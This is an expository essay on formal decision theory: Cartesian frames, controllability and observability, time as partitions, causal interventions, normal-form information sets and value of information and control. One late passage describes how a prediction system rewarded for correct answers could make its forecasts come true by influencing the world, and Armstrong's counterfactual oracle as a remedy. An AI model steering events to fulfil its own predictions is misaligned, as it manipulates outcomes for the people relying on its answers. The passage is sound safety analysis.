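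In the usual kind of causal model, one may set any variables to any values in any combination. For n yes-or-no variables, this gives 3ⁿ interventions, since each variable can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. For each world, some row then produces that world whatever the context. Every event except ∅ and W therefore becomes controllable, and only those two trivial events remain observable, as for the all-powerful agent of C₅.

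### Restricting the interventions

There are still good reasons to restrict the set. Heckerman and Shachter describe a gas in an insulated cylinder with a movable lid. If the lid moves freely, placing weights on it sets the pressure, which determines the volume. If someone fixes the lid in place, this sets the volume, which determines the pressure. Which variable causes the other therefore depends on the kind of action. The laws of physics don't allow anyone to set both independently.

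*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) includes a set of allowed interventions in the definition of a causal model. The set contains whichever interventions the modeller cares about, for example those on variables "under our control". In one example, a campaign can air two advertisements before a vote by 99 people, and the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. A background variable for each voter determines how that person votes for each combination of advertisements. There are four combinations and two possible votes for each, so a voter can be one of 2⁴ = 16 types. The campaign controls which advertisements run, but it controls the result only if some combination wins, and another loses, whatever the voters' types.

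Beckers and Halpern want to say when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. In this example, the simple model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's total and who won. It matters that nobody may intervene on a single vote, because if someone could set the third voter's vote to "for", they say, it would be unclear which intervention in the simple model this should correspond to.

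A frame doesn't have this difficulty, because its rows need not be interventions on named variables. Replacing every world in a row by its less detailed version always gives a row of the coarse table. In the row for the third voter, the first group's total is at least one in every column, so that event becomes ensurable, even though the row doesn't set any variable of the simple model to a particular value. However, the coarse table no longer shows which of its rows are interventions in the causal sense.

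### Setting a variable without controlling it

One might still expect that an agent who can intervene on a variable controls it, and that an agent who controls an event does so by intervening on it. Peters and Halpern give an example in which both are false. Suzy plays a game with two shells, and there is a dollar under the first. She turns over one shell, and then the house turns over the other. She wins the dollar if she picked the first shell. There is only one context:

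| Allowed intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **turn over shell 1** | both shells turned over, Suzy wins a dollar |
| **turn over shell 2** | both shells turned over, Suzy wins nothing |

The agent is allowed to intervene only on the shells, but she doesn't control whether either shell is turned over, because both always end up turned over. She controls whether she wins, although no allowed intervention sets her winnings directly.

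No ordinary structural model with the same three variables gives this table. Such a model would compute her winnings from the two shells, which have the same values in both outcomes. Adding a fourth variable for Suzy's choice would repair the model. Peters and Halpern call this variable redundant, since the intervention already describes what she did. An influence diagram would include it as a decision node. In a frame, her choice is always a row, but it is an event only if the worlds record it.

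In their model of an electrical circuit, the operators can keep the charge on a capacitor within its limit by setting the current, but not by setting the charge itself. The charge swings up and down, and the capacitor breaks if the charge goes above 6. If the operators do nothing, this happens just after time 4. Setting the charge to 0 at time 4 doesn't save the capacitor, because the current is still flowing and soon carries the charge above 6. If they instead open the circuit at time 3 and close it at time 4, they set the current to 0 for that period, and the charge then stays nearly constant. With the starting conditions known, the table has one column, and the event "the charge never goes above 6" is controllable.

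A controllable event need not be one that the agent sets directly. An option that ensures "X is x" may change other variables' mechanisms, which do(X = x) leaves alone. Heckerman and Shachter's definitions give a partial test for whether a decision acts directly on X. A decision is a *direct intervention* on X if X responds to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. For example, a doctor might pay a patient to take a treatment. A small payment affects the patient's recovery only through the treatment, but a large one may not be a direct intervention, because the patient can spend it on better health care.

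### What the missing rows hide

The test is only partial because it compares the options in the table and no others. The man with the stolen money shows what can go wrong. Suppose he is one of two kinds of people. The first kind doesn't care about wealth, and the second would enjoy being wealthy but feels guilty about stolen money:

| | Doesn't care about wealth | Wants wealth but feels guilty |
|---|---|---|
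| **do nothing** | poor, unhappy | poor, unhappy |
| **give stolen money** | wealthy, unhappy | wealthy, unhappy |
| **give honest money** | wealthy, unhappy | wealthy, happy |

With only the first two options, the columns are identical and merge into one. Happiness doesn't respond to anything, and the gift of stolen money counts as a direct intervention on wealth. Adding the third row makes the columns differ. In the second column, stolen and honest money make the man equally wealthy but not equally happy, so the choice between gifts is not a direct intervention on his wealth.

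The two-row table doesn't determine what the third row should be, because a column gives worlds only for the agent's options. Halpern and Peters (2021), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, build the same limit into their formal language. It has sentences of the form "after setting X to x, such-and-such holds" only for allowed interventions, so one can't state a claim about any other intervention.

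When every intervention is allowed, one can find out whether Y affects Z by comparing rows that differ only in how they set Y. Peters and Halpern show that a table with finitely many variables and all interventions comes from an ordinary structural model without loops exactly when it satisfies certain axioms. One axiom is that if Y affects Z, directly or through a chain of other variables, then Z doesn't affect Y. The shell game also satisfies the axioms for structural models in general, but this doesn't guarantee that such a model exists, because only two interventions are allowed.

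Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, obtains a graph from preferences instead of outcomes, again with every intervention available. Schenone extends Savage's theory so that the decision maker first chooses which variables to set and at what values, and then bets on the others. Unlike Savage's theory, the extension distinguishes seeing that Mr Kane has earned a degree, which tells an economist something about his ability, from forcing him to get one, which doesn't. Education causes earnings if, with ability and everything else set to fixed values, setting education differently changes which bets on earnings the economist prefers. Schenone proves that a loop-free graph represents her preferences exactly when they satisfy three axioms, roughly that causes don't run in circles, that a variable's causes always carry information about it, and that two variables neither of which causes the other are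 independent once their causes are known. There is only one such graph, and its arrows run from cause to effect. A fourth axiom makes her beliefs after an intervention agree with Pearl's do-probabilities.

Because this definition relies on beliefs, it classifies the bet differently. If the only variables are Bet and Win and the coin is fair, setting the bet doesn't change the chance of winning, so the bet is not a cause. Schenone avoids this by requiring the model to include every variable that could matter. With the coin in the model and set to heads, the bet changes the chance of winning. Schenone also requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, so the model must allow some chance that the bookmaker pays out by mistake. More recently, Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, derived a causal model, probabilities and utilities together from preferences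 over interventions, and worked out when the causal model is unique.

We can add the missing rows to a frame, but doing so changes what the agent observes. The umbrella diagram has an information link from Weather and also allows the intervention do(Weather = rain), because the person who intervenes need not be the person who decides. A frame has only one agent, so a row for this intervention would make rain unobservable, as the cloud-seeding row did.

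Deleting columns gives the same result as an intervention only in some cases. It works for the weather, because assuming rain in C₂ leaves the rainy column, which is also what remains after applying do(Weather = rain) and merging identical columns. Suppose instead that she sees only a rain gauge that is always right. Assuming a wet gauge also leaves only the rainy column. But if someone pours water into the gauge, she sees a wet gauge on sunny days as well, and her table contains no world with a sunny day and a wet gauge. To describe this intervention, the modeller needs a second frame, with the person pouring the water as its agent.

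## Whether the order of decisions can be read from the table

In an influence diagram, an early decision can affect a variable that the decision maker knows when she makes a later decision. In the diagram for the machine that tests for primes, Compute affects Result, and Answer has an information link from Result. This can't happen within a single frame, because by Garrabrant's column lemma an agent can't observe anything that its choice affects. The agent chooses only once, by picking a row, which is a complete plan that includes what to do after learning something partway through. To describe an agent that acts, learns something and acts again, we need a second frame and a way to get to it from the original.

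### Three digits

Garrabrant's example is a game in which two players write a three-digit binary number. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe sees it and writes the second, and Yosef sees hers and writes the third. A world is the finished number, so there are eight worlds, from 000 to 111. From Yosef's side Zoe is part of the environment, so her digit is a chance node:

```
[First] ------> (Second) ------> [Third]
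   |                                ^
   |                                |
   +--------------------------------+
```

The lower arrow is a *memory link*. It means that Yosef still knows his own first digit when he writes the third.

Zoe can write 0, write 1, copy Yosef's digit or write the opposite, which gives four columns. Yosef has two choices for the first digit, and for the third he can write 0, write 1, copy Zoe's digit or write its opposite. This gives eight rows:

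| Y | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe writes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then the opposite of Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
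| **1, then the opposite of Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Zoe's digit is not observable in Y. In the column where she copies, her digit is 0 in the upper four rows and 1 in the lower four, so the column is mixed. Yosef observes only the trivial events, although in four of his rows what he writes depends on Zoe's digit. To observe her digit under the definition, he must be able to make everything he does depend on it, and he can't, because he writes the first digit before she writes hers. He can observe her digit only for the purpose of choosing the third.

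*Externalising* the first digit makes this precise. The operation needs a partition of the worlds, which is a way of sorting them into groups that don't overlap. Here one group has the numbers that begin with 0 and the other has those that begin with 1. Two rows of Y belong together if, in every column, they lead to worlds in the same group, so the upper four rows form one set and the lower four another. The new environment picks one of these sets along with an old column. The new agent picks a row from each set, in readiness for either. In symbols, if B is the collection of sets of rows, a new option is a function q that picks a row q(b) from each b in B, and

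q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b)·e

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the operation as splitting a team. One member chooses the set that the team's act comes from, and the other has a function that picks a particular act from each set. The new frame takes the member with the function as its agent and treats the teammate as part of the environment. In this game the two teammates are Yosef at the first digit and Yosef at the third.

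The new agent has 4 × 4 = 16 options. The new environment has 2 × 4 = 8 states, which merge into four, one for each pair of opening digits:

| If the first digit is 0 | If the first digit is 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write 0 | write 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| write 0 | write 1 | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| write 0 | copy Zoe | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| write 0 | opposite | 000 | 010 | 101 | 110 |
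| write 1 | write 0 | 001 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| write 1 | write 1 | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| write 1 | copy Zoe | 001 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| write 1 | opposite | 001 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| copy Zoe | write 0 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| copy Zoe | write 1 | 000 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| copy Zoe | copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| copy Zoe | opposite | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| opposite | write 0 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
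| opposite | write 1 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| opposite | copy Zoe | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| opposite | opposite | 001 | 010 | 101 | 110 |

In this table, Y₁, Zoe's digit is now the same throughout each column, and the sixteen rows are all the ways of choosing one entry per column. Yosef can therefore combine any two rows along any set of columns, and Zoe's digit is observable. His own first digit, which he controlled in Y, is also observable.

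Yosef has twice as many rows in Y₁ as in Y, even though he has lost a choice. In Y he chooses the first digit, so a row that begins with 0 needs no instructions for what to do after a 1. In Y₁ the environment supplies the first digit, so each row needs instructions for both 0 and 1.

A more familiar way to advance the story is to suppose that Yosef has written 0 and delete the lower four rows of Y. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *committing*. After merging, the table has four rows and two columns in the pattern of C₂, and Zoe's digit is observable there too. Committing to 1 gives a similar table, and Y₁ is the product of the two. Committing discards the worlds that Yosef has ruled out, while externalising keeps them all and gives him a plan for each case. Garrabrant prefers to keep them, for the same reason he prefers the updateless view of observation.

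### Time as a partition

Garrabrant generalises the example into a definition. A partition of the worlds is observable if each of its groups is an observable event. For partitions V and T, V is *observable after time T* if V is observable in the frame that results from externalising T.

To see why a partition can stand for a time, think of each world as a complete history. A moment sorts histories into groups that agree up to that moment, and a later moment sorts them more finely. At the start all histories are in one group, and at the end each is in a group of its own. Yosef's game has four such moments:

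| Moment | Distinct rows | Distinct columns | Controllable events | Observable events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After the second digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| End | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

Nothing changes when Zoe writes, because her digit was never part of Yosef's choice. At the end he is a bystander, like the agent of C₄. Each of these frames describes Yosef from a particular moment onwards.

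Over time, the set of controllable events can only shrink, and the set of observable events can only grow. For control, suppose the later agent can ensure an event whatever its environment does, where that environment includes its earlier self. The earlier agent makes both the early and the later choices, so it can ensure the same event by making any early choice and then following the later agent's plan. The same argument applies to prevention.

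Suppose S is observable at the start, and take two options of the later agent. Each option consists of one row from each set of rows. Within any one set, the original agent can splice the two chosen rows into a row that follows the first where S holds and the second elsewhere. In every column the spliced row leads to the same world as one of the two, and both rows agree on everything that has been externalised, so the spliced row belongs to the same set. The later agent can therefore choose the spliced row in every set, so S is still observable.

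Garrabrant concludes that an agent passing through time gives up control in exchange for being able to condition on more. This holds even for a student who qualifies as a surgeon and can then do things she couldn't do at eighteen. Her frame at eighteen already had a row for "train, then operate", and her later frame still has columns in which she never trained.

The modeller has to supply the partition, and the definition doesn't require it to be the right one. Suppose someone externalises the third digit of Y instead of the first. The two rows that always end in 0 form one part, the two that always end in 1 form another, and each of the other four rows is its own part. The operation works as smoothly as before and gives the new agent 2 × 2 = 4 options. But this agent observes the third digit and still chooses the first digit in some columns, which is backwards.

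The table contains some evidence against the backwards order, because Zoe's digit is observable after the first digit but not after the third. Garrabrant suggested using such evidence to look for time instead of assuming it. He proposed collecting every pair of partitions for which some part of the agent could choose between the groups of one while observing the other, then finding how fine each partition can be given the other. He thought the boundary of what is possible looks a lot like time. A reader asked whether "could choose" meant ensuring or controlling. The idea remained a suggestion for future work.

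Garrabrant's later *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) defines order using a different structure, a set of possibilities described by independent *factors*. One value for each factor picks out exactly one possibility. One variable comes before another if the factors that determine the first are among those that determine the second. In Yosef's game the factors could be his first digit, Zoe's reply to a 0, her reply to a 1, and his rule for the third digit. His first digit depends on one factor, Zoe's digit on three and his last digit on all four, so the definition gives the correct order. But the modeller has supplied the factors, and they already separate Yosef's early choice from his late one.

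The same work redefines observation for one part of an agent, such as the self that acts only if E holds. This part observes E if its choice shares no factors with E and makes no difference to anything the agent cares about when E fails. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor fills a see-through box only if it expects the agent to act in a certain way on seeing the money. The contents depend on the agent's choice, which violates the first condition, so the agent doesn't observe them even though the box is transparent. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays a reward, but only if the agent would have handed over the money. The toss doesn't depend on the agent's choice, but the agent still doesn't observe it, because the choice affects the payoff however the coin lands, which violates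 the second condition.

### What Yosef remembers

The diagram of the three-digit game has a memory link from First to Third. If Yosef forgets his first digit, the link disappears, and his rule for the third digit can depend only on Zoe's:

| Parents of Third | Policies | Distinct rows |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 |
| First and Second | 2 × 16 = 32 | 8 |

With the link, a policy specifies what to write after each of the four possible openings. A policy that begins with 0 never reaches the openings 10 and 11, so its instructions for them don't affect any cell. The 32 policies fall into eight groups of four identical rows, and both diagrams collapse to Y. Yosef gains nothing from remembering his first digit, because he chose it without any information and his plan alone determines it.

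A memory link can show in the table when the earlier choice depended on something that the later self doesn't know. Suppose Zoe writes the first digit, and Yosef sees it and writes the other two. There are two columns, one for each of Zoe's digits, and the number of rows depends on what he knows when he writes the last digit:

| What Yosef knows at the last digit | Policies | Distinct rows |
|---|---|---|
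| Nothing | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| His own second digit | 4 × 4 = 16 | 12 |
| Zoe's digit | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |
| Both | 4 × 16 = 64 | 16 |

In the second line Yosef can use his own digit as a note to himself. He copies Zoe's digit, forgets hers and then copies his own, which gives 000 or 111. Without the memory link he can't make the last digit match Zoe's. The link adds four rows of this kind, but Zoe's digit is still not observable, because he can't write the same second digit whichever digit Zoe writes and then make the third depend on hers. In the last line the memory link again has no effect, since his policy and Zoe's digit together determine what he wrote. The same is true whenever the later self knows everything the earlier self knew. The breeder who keeps no records, by contrast, has forgotten a test result, and knowing that he gave an injection last month would tell him something about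 it.

Externalising has a related limitation. Externalising the first digit from Y leaves one decision, so the correspondence for a single decision applies. The observable events of Y₁ are the sixteen events that the first two digits determine, so one would draw links into Third from both First and Second. But Y is the same table whether or not Yosef forgets, so Y₁ represents him as remembering even when he forgets.

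The eight-row version of the second game, in which Yosef knows nothing when he chooses the last digit, shows why. If one externalises his second digit, the last digit can depend on the *rule* he used for the second, such as "copy Zoe", but not on the digit the rule produced. The later self always knows the earlier self's plan. In the original game, the plan for the first digit is the digit itself, so knowing the plan amounts to remembering the digit. A modeller who reads a diagram off the table this way will therefore draw some of the links that the no-forgetting rule adds by convention, even if the agent has no memory.

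### Information sets without a tree

Game theorists were trying to recover the order of moves from a table long before Garrabrant. In a game tree, an *information set* is a set of positions that a player can't tell apart on her turn. Different trees can have the same table but different information sets. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) looked for evidence of information sets in the table itself and found it in a property they call strategic independence.

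Their definition of a *normal-form information set* translates easily into the language of frames. Take a set R of the player's rows and a set F of columns. Together they form a normal-form information set if

for all r, s ∈ R there is a t ∈ R such that t·e = r·e for every e ∈ F, and t·e = s·e for every e ∉ F.

In the original definition, the cells contain payoffs, and the columns are combinations of the other players' strategies. The splicing condition is otherwise almost the same as Garrabrant's. If an event S is observable, then all the rows, together with the columns inside S, form a normal-form information set. But the original definition describes what the player knows by a set of columns, so it applies even if no set of worlds corresponds to that knowledge. It also allows R to omit some rows.

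Leaving out rows makes it possible to find Yosef's later decision in Y without externalising anything:

| Rows in R | Columns in F | Yosef's position |
|---|---|---|
| the four that begin with 0 | Zoe writes 0, Zoe copies | after 00 |
| the four that begin with 0 | Zoe writes 1, Zoe writes the opposite | after 01 |
| the four that begin with 1 | Zoe writes 0, Zoe writes the opposite | after 10 |
| the four that begin with 1 | Zoe writes 1, Zoe copies | after 11 |

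These are the four positions in which a Yosef with a memory could find himself, and identifying them did not require specifying a time. The reverse order fails this test. If Yosef had settled on a last digit of 0 and then learned something about Zoe before choosing the first digit, he would need a row that begins with 0 in some columns and with 1 in others, and Y has no such row. The definition also admits many trivial cases, such as any set of rows with all the columns, so it produces a list of possible decision points rather than a finished tree.

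Also, some tables have no tree that fits the whole list. In *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (working paper, Mailath 1993; published, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson 1994), a tree *represents* a table if, for every normal-form information set, the player makes the corresponding choice knowing that the others have chosen from the relevant columns. The article gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a tree to exist, and an algorithm that builds one whenever it does.

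A small table with five worlds illustrates the problem:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A | A | B |
| **Centre** | D | E | B |
| **Bottom** | D | C | C |

Top and Centre give the same world if the column is Right, so the row player can choose between them as if he knew that the column wasn't Right. He can likewise choose between Centre and Bottom as if he knew that it wasn't Left. The column player can choose between Left and Middle as if she knew that the row wasn't Top, and between Middle and Right as if she knew that it wasn't Bottom. In a tree, one player has to move first. If the row player does, his first move separates Centre from at least one of the other rows without information about the column, even though those two rows give the same world in one of the columns. The column player faces the same difficulty, so no tree represents this table. Each player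 acts as if the other had already moved, rather like the two agents who predict each other. Garrabrant wanted a theory without a built-in order for this kind of case.

### Whether the table is enough

Even when a suitable tree exists, it is rarely the only one. Two trees have the same *reduced normal form*, the table with duplicate strategies merged, exactly when a series of inessential transformations turns one into the other. This result came from work by Thompson in 1952 and by Elmes and Reny in 1994, according to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*.

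Thompson used four transformations. One swaps the order of two moves when neither player knows what the other did. Another combines two successive moves by the same player into one, and a third adds a move that makes no difference. The fourth, called inflation–deflation, splits or joins positions that a player could tell apart only by remembering a choice they made earlier at a single information set. It adds or removes Yosef's memory link in the three-digit game. It doesn't apply when Zoe goes first, because Yosef then writes his second digit at two different information sets, one for each of her digits. Elmes and Reny showed that modifying the rule for adding a move makes inflation–deflation unnecessary for games in which players never forget.

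Many theorists took this result as a reason to work only with the reduced table. If two trees are two ways of drawing the same problem, a good prediction shouldn't depend on the drawing. Solution concepts defined on trees do depend on it. For example, a strategy combination is "subgame perfect" if it is an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree, and it can lose that status after an inessential transformation. Mailath and colleagues supported the table in a different way, by using normal-form information sets to define counterparts of subgame perfection and other tree-based ideas entirely within the reduced normal form.

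Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger object that the reduced table can fail to be the full table of any tree. Their example is a short game in which player 1 stops or continues, then player 2 stops or continues, and then player 1 chooses again. There are four ways for the game to go:

| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 1 | 1 |
| **continue, then stop** | 2 | 3 |
| **continue, then continue** | 2 | 4 |

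The full table has another row, because if player 1 stops at once he could still have either plan for the move he never reaches. Merging the identical rows leaves him three strategies. A player's number of strategies is the product of the numbers of choices at each of his decision points. Three is prime, so in a tree that gave the merged table directly, player 1 would have to decide at a single point with three choices, and player 2 at a single point with two. If player 1 goes first, only one of his choices can lead to player 2's decision, so two rows must be constant, but only one is. If player 2 goes first, one column must be constant, but neither is. Player 2 might instead move without knowing which of two ways player 1 had continued, but that tree has five endings, not four.

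The argument depends on the cells containing complete courses of play. If they contain payoffs, two different endings may be worth the same, and the table doesn't show which ties come from the tree and which are coincidences. A frame with detailed worlds is closer to the table of plays than to the table of payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger conclude that rebuilding the tree requires a record of which strategies were merged. The biextensional collapse discards the same record.

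Some theories of behaviour depend on that record. In a cognitive hierarchy model, the least sophisticated players choose at random and the others respond to players less sophisticated than themselves. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli shows that such a model makes the same predictions for all trees with the same full table, but its predictions may change when the table is reduced. In the short game, a player 1 who picks a strategy at random stops at once half the time when choosing from the four in the full table, but a third of the time when choosing from the three in the reduced table.

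*On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* also argues that tables are in general inadequate, based on how players learn or evolve. Small changes to the payoffs in a typical table don't alter the general pattern of these dynamics, but they often do when the table comes from a tree. Trees force ties between cells, like the repeated 1 and 2 above, which a table filled in at random would almost never have.

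One could also choose a tree by convention. *The Canonical Extensive Form of a Game Form* (Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg, 1999) assigns every table a unique tree that preserves the table's symmetries and is as small as possible in a certain sense. This is useful to someone who needs a tree, but a tree chosen for its symmetry and size is not evidence of who moved first.

### When there is no order to find

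All of these attempts assume that the moves had an order. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed a model without that assumption. It has a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a state of nature. A configuration specifies the state of nature and every agent's action. Each agent's information is a partition of the configurations into groups, and the agent's rule must give the same action for every configuration in a group. The model has no arrows or times, and an agent's information may concern any agent's action.

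Some information partitions are incompatible. Suppose two players each write 0 or 1 after seeing what the other wrote. If one copies and the other writes the opposite, no pair of digits fits both rules, and if both copy, two pairs do. Witsenhausen calls a model *solvable* if every combination of decision rules, together with any state of nature, leads to exactly one configuration. It is *causal* if one can order the agents so that each one's information depends only on nature and on the agents before it. This order may vary with what happens. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two players moves first, and the second player then sees the first one's move. An influence diagram of this game would need arrows in both directions between the two decisions, which would make a loop.

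A causal model is always solvable, but the converse is false. Witsenhausen's counterexample has three agents and can be retold with a three-digit number. Each player writes one digit and learns the answer to one question:

| Player who writes | Question |
|---|---|
| the first digit | Is the second digit 1 and the third 0? |
| the second digit | Is the third digit 1 and the first 0? |
| the third digit | Is the first digit 1 and the second 0? |

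Nobody can go first, because each question is about the other two players' digits. Yet whatever rules the players adopt, exactly one number fits all three rules. For instance, if everyone writes 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", that number is 000, and if everyone does the reverse, it is 111.

A frame requires only solvability, since each cell must contain exactly one world, while a tree also requires causality. The player of the first digit therefore has a table, with her four rules as rows and the sixteen combinations of the other players' rules as columns. Whichever digit she writes, the answer to her question is "yes" exactly when the second player's rule is to write 1 on hearing "no" and the third player's is to write 0 on hearing "no". The answer is observable to her because it is the same throughout each column and she has a rule for every way of responding to it. By symmetry, the other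 two players can also observe the answers to their questions. Each player's table looks like that of someone who learns a fact and then acts on it, but no order of moves is consistent with all three tables.

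## What the table loses without probabilities and variables

A Cartesian frame can describe even Witsenhausen's three players because it requires so little of the modeller. For example, it doesn't require probabilities. For the forecast in the umbrella story, we can calculate what is lost by leaving them out.

### What the forecast is worth

In the forecast table F, she hears "rain" or "sun", and her policy can depend only on that. The chance of rain is again 0.3, and the utilities from *Sequential Decisions* are again 70 and 0 for a wet day with and without the umbrella, and 20 and 100 for a dry day. Suppose the forecast is right with probability q in either kind of weather. If she carries the umbrella exactly when the forecast is rain, her expected utility is

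0.3 × [70q + 0(1 − q)] + 0.7 × [100q + 20(1 − q)] = 14 + 77q

Never carrying it gives 70 whatever q is, so following the forecast is better only if q is above 8/11 (about 73 per cent).

| Accuracy of the forecast | Best policy | Expected utility | Gain from the forecast | Is rain observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never carry | 70 | 0 | no |
| 70% | never carry | 70 | 0 | no |
| 80% | carry if the forecast is rain | 75.6 | 5.6 | no |
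| 99% | carry if the forecast is rain | 90.23 | 20.23 | no |
| 100% | carry if the forecast is rain | 91 | 21 | yes |

The 70 per cent forecast contains information, but not enough to change what she does. Carrying the umbrella is the better choice only when the chance of rain is above 53 per cent, and after this forecast of rain the chance is exactly 50 per cent.

The frame is the same in the first four lines. As long as the forecast is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, all four combinations of forecast and weather can occur, and F has a column for each. At 100 per cent, the two columns for wrong forecasts disappear and rain becomes observable. Rain is also observable at 0 per cent, since the weather can be inferred just as well from a forecast that is always wrong.

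Attaching the utilities to the worlds doesn't help much by itself. Someone who has the payoffs but no probabilities might choose the row with the best worst case. In F that row is "always carry", which never gives less than 20 but has an expected utility of only 35. She would choose it whether the accuracy was 50 per cent or 99 per cent.

The frame also includes some distinctions that don't increase her expected utility. In the textbook's version with three forecasts, she should leave the umbrella at home whether the forecast is "sunny" or "cloudy". If the forecaster stopped distinguishing these two, her best expected utility would stay at 77, but the number of observable events would fall from eight to four.

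### The value of information and of control

Decision analysts call the gain in the fourth column the *value of information*. It is the best expected utility with an information link from a variable to the decision, minus the best without that link. In one case, a frame determines this value for all probabilities and utilities. If an event is already observable, adding a link from it gives the agent no new rows, so the value is zero.

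An influence diagram can rule out value in many more cases, using only its arrows. Everitt and colleagues give the example of software that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The person's fitness depends on the calories and on physical activity, which the software can't observe. It observes the step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The estimate is useless because everything it indicates about physical activity comes from the step count, which the software already has. Physical activity would be worth observing.

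The general test, called *d-separation*, checks whether every path between two variables is blocked, given which variables are known. A path can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable on the path blocks it unless two of the path's arrows meet head to head there. In that case, the variable blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is known. This is why rain and sprinkler use become related once someone sees that the grass is wet.

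For a single decision, a variable that the decision doesn't affect can have value exactly when an unblocked path connects it to a utility node that the decision does affect. The decision and its other observations are treated as known when checking whether a path is blocked. Earlier work, including Lauritzen and Nilsson's, had proved that a variable without such a path has no value. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that whenever such a path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities gives the variable positive value. In the simplest case, the variable is a fair coin, and the agent receives 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises the best expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.

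A path with arrows that meet head to head needs a more elaborate construction. Suppose the agent must guess a hidden coin and knows only whether it matches a second coin. This doesn't help the agent guess until it also sees the second coin, when it can work out the hidden one exactly. In both cases, the criterion establishes only that a variable could be valuable in some model with these arrows. The 70 per cent forecast, for example, meets the criterion but has no value with the textbook's numbers.

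The *value of control* is the corresponding gain from being able to decide how a variable behaves. Without a forecast, a woman who could choose the weather would make it dry and leave her umbrella at home, for a utility of 100 instead of 70, so control of the weather is worth 30 to her. It is worth 24.4 with a forecast that is 80 per cent accurate, and 9 with a perfect one. Unlike Garrabrant's notion of control, the value of control also applies to things she cannot influence.

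Everitt and colleagues test whether a variable can have value of control in a diagram with one decision by first deleting the information links that d-separation shows to be useless. The variable can have value of control exactly when a directed path still leads from it to a utility node. In the calorie example, the software would gain from controlling physical activity, which affects fitness directly, and from making the step count more accurate, which would improve its recommendations. It would gain nothing from improving the distance estimate. If exercise makes gym clothes dirty, seeing dirty clothes may be informative, but dirtying them some other way won't improve anyone's fitness.

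The difference between having an incentive to influence the world and being able to influence it matters for a system that is rewarded for answering questions correctly. If such a system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, the prediction may frighten off investors and so come true. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy proposed by Armstrong, the *counterfactual oracle*, which tosses a biased coin after each question. If the coin lands one way, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. If it lands the other way, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on whether it was correct. The system can therefore influence the world only when doing so cannot increase its reward. A pair of frames could represent the influence in the first case and its absence in the second, but not the incentive, because the worlds in a frame have no utilities.

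Utilities are easy to add to the table, but the arrows are harder to restore. Suppose the radio station chooses its forecasts by tossing a coin. Its diagram has no arrow from Weather to Forecast, and the only path from Forecast to the utility runs through Umbrella, which blocks it, so the forecast is worthless whatever the probabilities and utilities are. Adding an arrow from Weather to Forecast opens a second path, and the forecast may be valuable. Both diagrams give the table F after identical columns are merged, so the frame cannot show that the arrow was missing, although its absence was the modeller's strongest claim about the forecast.

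Calculating the value of information or control requires a probability for each column and a utility for each world, and a frame has neither. The graphical criteria don't require numbers, but they do require a list of variables, the arrows between them and the variables that the payoff depends on, and a frame doesn't include these either.

### Criteria for several decisions

With several decisions, deleting one useless information link can make another useless, so the test has to be repeated until it finds no more links to delete. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that the links it deletes have no value. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that any remaining link from a chance node can have value. This result covers *soluble* diagrams, in which one can always find the best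 rule for a decision without knowing the rules followed at earlier decisions. Every diagram of an agent that never forgets is soluble, and so are some diagrams of agents that forget.

The coin-matching example is no longer enough for the proof. If the agent also sees the coin at a later decision, it can match the coin then and gains nothing from seeing it at the first decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore give the later decision a separate task. There are two hidden bits, and the agent's first decision determines which one it sees before the later decision. It must then name one of the bits and state its value, and it can be sure of being right only about the bit it has seen. It earns one point for stating the value correctly and another for naming the bit whose number matches the coin. To be certain of both points, the agent has to look at the coin at the first decision and reveal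 the bit with that number.

The criterion fails for links from earlier decisions. Suppose the agent makes two decisions that both affect the payoff, the first without any information. The link from the first to the second meets the criterion, but it has no value because the agent can settle on the best first action in advance. For the same reason, Yosef gained nothing from remembering the first digit he wrote.

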